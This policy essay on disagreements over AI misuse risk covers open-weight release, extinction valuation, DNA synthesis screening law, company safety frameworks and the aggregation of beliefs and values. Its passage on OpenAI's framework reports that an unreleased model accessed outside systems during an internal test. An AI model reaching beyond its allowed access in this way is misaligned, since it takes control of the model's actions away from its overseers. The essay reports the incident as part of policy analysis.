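Nathan Lambert's position depends more on his forecast that even a leak of the Mythos weights would have caused no step change in harm. If he came to believe that the next release would probably shut down power grids, he would be unlikely to defend it on the same grounds. His and Xu's economic case against a ban would still apply, but it would have to outweigh a much greater expected harm.

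Anthropic's researchers also base their criticism of GLM-5.3 on Δp. If they and Lambert agreed on how much damage would follow, most of their stated disagreement would probably disappear, but their employers' commercial interests would remain. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang wants more American open models, sells the chips that models run on. A company can have a commercial reason to keep its position whatever the risk turns out to be, and that reason is neither a belief about the danger nor a view about what is good for society.

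In any case, people are far from agreeing on Δp. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from a model much as SaferAI does, but then multiply the result by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through a company's public interface and lower if the company vets its users. It can exceed 1 for open-weight models, because people can copy them, retrain them, remove their safeguards and build them into automated tools.

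They say that the evidence for these factors is the weakest part of their cyber model, and small differences in the factors have large effects. If one person sets the factor for open weights at 1.2 and another sets it at 6, their estimates of total harm differ fivefold. But someone choosing between open weights and a public interface needs to know only the extra harm from openness, which is 0.2 times the harm from the public interface by the first estimate and 5 times by the second, a 25-fold difference. Much of the apparent conflict between people who value freedom and people who value safety could therefore come from different guesses about a multiplier that nobody has measured.

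Experts disagree about whether open models need their own rules. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). A statement proposing separate thresholds for open models was among the three most divisive. Its average rating was −0.42 among participants from private companies and 0.52 among everyone else. The survey did not measure how dangerous participants thought open models were, so the split could come from beliefs, values or business interests. Participants also did not agree on how to justify a threshold, although the options included cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, limits from other industries and people's own preferences.

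Responsibility is a further difficulty. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises the views of Delphi experts, who gave developers much of the responsibility for addressing risks, but a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power to address them.

### Privacy and research against monitoring

A company that keeps its weights private can look for attackers only by examining what its customers type. Even if everyone agreed that this screening stops one serious attack every ten years, some people would still object to a company inspecting millions of private conversations, while others would readily accept it. Privacy concerns are common in public argument about AI. The podcast interviews include 57 conclusions about surveillance and privacy, but these were outside the three debates that Koçak and colleagues analysed.

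The opposing positions are clearest in security research. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected defenders, but Joshua Saxe argued against restrictive policies for both closed and open models, and Hugging Face found that guardrails hindered its own defence.

Saxe and Hugging Face seem to object mainly on factual grounds. They think that restrictions hamper defenders, which would make everyone less safe. If they and Anthropic agreed on a Δp that included this harm, and it still favoured restriction, little of that objection would remain. Such an agreement would not satisfy a researcher who believes that nobody should need a company's permission to study such an important technology. To tell which objection a person has, one could ask whether they would accept vetting that took five minutes and never turned away an honest applicant. Someone who says yes is worried about harm to defence, while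 someone who says no probably objects to needing permission.

### Does extinction count for more than the deaths it causes?

An epidemic that killed everyone would cause about 1% more deaths than one that killed 99% of people, so someone who counts only deaths should think it about 1% worse. Someone who also cares about the people who would otherwise have lived later will think it far worse.

Growiec and Prettner take the second view, since in their model extinction destroys all future welfare. How much that loss matters depends on the discount rate, which sets how quickly the planner's concern fades with time. With θ at 1.5 and growth at 30%, a planner who discounts the future by 3% a year would accept an AI that was certain to end humanity if it took at least 196 years to do so. With the same technology, a planner who discounts the future by 0.2% a year would require at least 3,567 years.

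Koçak and colleagues cite Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025) for the argument that existential risk distracts from more immediate harms such as misinformation and lost jobs. That argument may rest on a factual belief, since someone who thinks AI has almost no chance of causing extinction can ignore the possibility without caring any less about future generations. The disagreement with people who prioritize existential risk would clearly be about values only if Bender and Hanna accepted, say, a 1% chance of extinction and still put the nearer harms first.

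In misuse policy, this question affects which attacks to guard against. Suppose two officials agree that one kind of attack has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, and that another has a 10% chance each year of killing 10,000. The expected deaths are 800 and 1,000 a year. If they can prevent only one, an official who counts only deaths will choose the second, but an official who thinks extinction is even twice as bad as the deaths it involves will choose the first.

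## What can decision-makers do once a dispute has been split?

Officials have to decide which attacks to guard against before everyone agrees on how bad extinction would be. Once they know whether a disagreement is about facts or values, they can reserve research for factual questions and votes for questions of value.

### Monitoring, wording and bargaining

Tests like Active Site's laboratory trial can resolve some factual cruxes, but they do not show who is trying to use AI for harm. Monitoring can provide some of that evidence. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons work. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function research, which enhances viruses to study them. Anthropic concluded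 that state actors of concern were linked to significant research with both peaceful and military uses and routinely evaded its access controls, but it did not take the cases as a sign of an imminent attack.

These cases are evidence about intent and access, although Anthropic acknowledges that intent is hard to determine. They don't show how common such attempts are. There were about ten if Anthropic detects half of them, but about a hundred if it detects one in twenty. A company could narrow that range by having testers pose as suspicious customers and counting how many it catches.

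Disagreements over definitions need agreed wording, as a recent California law on DNA synthesis shows. Someone could use made-to-order DNA to build a dangerous virus, so a 2024 federal framework describes how the companies that make it "should" screen orders and customers. California's AB 1864, signed on 30 September 2026, turns that guidance into law. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), specifies that "should" means a requirement and "encouraged" only a recommendation. It also adopts the September 2024 version of the framework, so a later federal revision cannot change what the California law means.

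In *AB 1864* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary noted that companies "should" have a process for assessing whether an order is legitimate. The later wording makes clear that a company must have a process, but it leaves other ambiguities. For example, a court may still have to decide how good the process must be.

The same bill shows how bargaining and voting can handle a conflict over values. Biocom California, which represents biotechnology companies and research institutions, opposed the draft unless legislators amended it. It objected to giving the state health department broad power over the industry and argued that the department lacked the expertise. It also objected to several technical rules, including one that would require companies to screen DNA as short as 50 units, down from 200. Biocom thought these rules would be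 expensive and might slow research, with uncertain security benefits.

The size of those benefits is a question of fact, but how much delay to research is acceptable for a given gain in safety is a question of value. Whether a state agency should have such power is also partly a question of value. Legislators did not try to make the two sides agree on either kind of question. The final law gives the health department no role in setting the rules and delays the stricter technical requirements until October 2027. It also raises the maximum penalty from $1,000 to $5,000 a day, so the industry did not get everything it wanted. By June the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) had received no timely opposition, and in August the Assembly approved the final version by 77 votes to 0.

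Most of the people who would suffer in an epidemic were not part of the negotiations, and elected legislators have a better claim to decide on their behalf than a company or a panel of biologists does. However, the vote doesn't show that the compromise struck the right balance.

### Promises that depend on a test result

People who disagree about the future can sometimes agree now on what to do if a test gives a particular result. Ben, the more relaxed of the two people in the earlier example, puts the added risk from releasing a model at 0.1% and would restrict it only above 0.5%. Suppose he would raise his estimate to 0.8% if a trial found that the model made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. He can promise today to support a restriction if the trial finds this. He thinks that result is only 5% likely, so he gives up little by promising. Ana thinks it is 60% likely,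 so in her view the promise gives her a good chance of getting the restriction she wants without having to change Ben's mind first.

Such a promise works only if people correctly predict how the result will change their views. When AI passed the virology test, experts' median estimate of the epidemic risk did not rise as their earlier forecasts had implied it would. If the experts had tied a restriction to that test, many might have felt bound to a policy they no longer thought the evidence justified. But if people could drop the promise whenever they reinterpreted the evidence, it would hardly commit them to anything.

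AI companies have faced this problem with their safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to add stricter safeguards if a model passed a stated level of capability, such as being able to help make dangerous weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it activated one set of these safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

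Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It reports that this mostly did not happen, because the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the results came in. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway. That is a reasonable way for one company to manage its own risk, but uncertainty is a weak argument for making a competitor do the same.

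In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, but did not weaken any existing protection. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In May the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger it had in mind, according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026).

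Critics dispute what the original promise was. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls that Anthropic employees never described the commitments as depending on what other companies did, and argues that the policy could have said so if they did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of whether people can trust the company's word. He also gives the opposing view of Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments.

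Karnofsky may be right that nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026. But the commenter has a point about drafting, since "We will pause if our main competitors have agreed to pause" is also a conditional commitment, and a company could have made it at the start.

OpenAI's trigger, by contrast, was clearly met. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" must have safeguards even during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

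Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was preparing a new version of the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test, and that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause suggests the company took the danger seriously. But OpenAI writes the thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them, and decides which safeguards are sufficient. Its leaders can also reject the advice of its internal safety group, although a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Someone who distrusts OpenAI has little reason to accept such a promise in place of a law.

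Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all companies and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached it. Outsiders could then check the result, and companies would feel less pressure to copy whichever competitor had the loosest rule. They think this is feasible for cyberattacks, because Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's High level describe roughly the same harm. They found too little evidence to justify any number for biology. Even if people agreed on the wording of a biology threshold, they would still need a test whose result they would all accept.

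### Agreement on DNA screening

Some measures attract support from people who disagree about almost everything else concerning AI. On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and dozens of scientists and security experts signed an open letter to American legislators, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress organised the letter.

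The signatories want to require companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines for making it, to check requests for dangerous sequences and, before shipping anything, to verify that customers are legitimate. They also want to require DNA providers to keep records of orders, so that investigators can trace a threat to its source even if no single order looked suspicious. Many large providers already do this voluntarily. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which favours mandatory screening, says that companies serving federally funded researchers already have to screen under an executive order of May 2025. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* identifies work done without federal money as the remaining gap.

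Sayash Kapoor and Nathan Lambert signed an open letter supporting mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening alongside Dario Amodei, though both are much less alarmed about AI than he is. Another signatory, Ben Brooks, wrote of "unusual bedfellows" in a comment reproduced in Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). The letter accommodates their differences by describing the evidence about AI's present effect on biological risk as "genuinely mixed" and stating that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

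That is possible because screening would reduce the whole risk of an attack with synthetic DNA, including the part unrelated to AI. If screening cost $20 million a year and halved the risk of an epidemic that would do $1 trillion of damage, it would be worth the money to anyone who put the yearly risk above 0.004%. The median estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys were at least 50 times as high, though they included laboratory accidents, which screening would do little to prevent. The signatories could therefore disagree widely about how much AI adds to the risk and still agree that screening is worth the money.

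The opposition is mostly about how to screen and who should be in charge. Biocom wanted federal rules instead of state ones and disliked the cost of the stricter requirements, but it did not reject screening altogether. Another objection is regulatory capture, the danger that established companies will shape the rules to burden smaller competitors. ARI finds this largely unpersuasive because the market is competitive, cheap screening tools exist, and regulators can adapt the standards to different kinds of business. Executives of several DNA companies signed the letter, perhaps to stop careless rivals from undercutting them, or perhaps because they expect compliance to be easier for them than for a newcomer. Data on what screening costs a small provider would help to show which motive matters more.

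The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced in January 2026, is meant to limit the burden. It would let providers offer faster checks to universities and other institutions with a good record, and would exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer screening.

Supporters may also find that they want different kinds of screening. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles a known one, or help someone split it into harmless-looking pieces. Supporters worried about this will want screening that looks for dangerous functions and compares orders over time, while those worried mainly about known viruses may be satisfied with screening against a simple list. The letter does not specify the minimum length to screen or exactly which sequences count as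 dangerous, and those were among the details Biocom contested in California.

### Spurious unanimity

People can also agree on a policy because their differences happen to cancel out. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". Suppose Cara and Dev are deciding whether to restrict a model. Both think that restricting it would lose 1 unit of benefit a year. Cara thinks that releasing it would add 0.05% to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, which she counts as a loss of 1,000 units. Dev thinks release would add 1%, but he counts the same catastrophe as a loss of only 50 units. Each therefore expects release to cause a loss of 0.5 units a year, which is less than the loss from restriction, so both favour release.

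Suppose a government averages their beliefs and their values separately. The average added risk is 0.525% and the average loss is 525 units. The expected loss is then about 2.76 units, so the government would restrict a model that both of them want released.

To see why, consider the four ways of pairing one person's belief with one person's valuation.

| | Cara's loss (1,000) | Dev's loss (50) |
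|---|---|---|
| Cara's belief (0.05%) | 0.5: release | 0.025: release |
| Dev's belief (1%) | 10: restrict | 0.5: release |

The average of these four results is 2.76. It is high because of the 10 in the bottom left, which combines Dev's pessimism about the risk with Cara's view of how bad the catastrophe would be. Neither of them holds both views, but that combination could be the right one.

Giving one person more weight rarely helps. If Cara's views get a weight of w in both averages and Dev's get 1 − w, the expected loss is 0.5 + 9.025 × w × (1 − w). This is above 1, and so favours restriction, for any w between about 6% and 94%. Unless the government adopts one person's views entirely, the expected loss is above 0.5, so there is some cost just above 0.5 at which the averages would favour the restriction even though Cara and Dev would both reject it.

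Economists have proved that this problem is general. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that no method can combine a group's beliefs and values separately, always respect its unanimous preferences, and avoid making one member a dictator. Mongin showed in 1995 that the difficulty remains even if the group does not combine the two separately. If members differ enough in both beliefs and values, the group can respect every unanimous preference and make choices that fit a single set of probabilities and values only by copying one member. Under stronger versions of the unanimity requirement, copying one member does not work either.

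Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler replied in 2004 that a group need not respect every unanimous preference. In their example, two men both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. At least one of them must be badly wrong about his chances, so their agreement is a poor reason to approve of the duel. Gilboa and his co-authors would require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Under that weaker rule, the group can use a weighted average of its members' probabilities and a weighted sum of their values without making any member a dictator. Cara and Dev disagree about the added risk, so the government would not have to follow their shared wish to release the model.

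The reply makes averaging consistent but leaves the weights unspecified. It also allows a government to impose a policy that everyone it consulted opposes, which would be hard to defend in public. The government would do better to show Cara and Dev why they agree and then investigate the risk, even though the findings could end their agreement. If the added risk were 0.525%, for example, only Cara would switch to favoring restrictions on the model.

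Officials can check for this problem by asking people for their estimates and valuations as well as their votes. A restriction on the model that cost only 0.02 units would be worthwhile under all four combinations in the table, the lowest of which is 0.025. Basic DNA screening may be cheap enough to have similarly broad support. The case is weaker for the costlier requirements that Biocom opposed, such as equipment that detects tampering in real time, because people who agree on a cheap measure may not agree on an expensive one.
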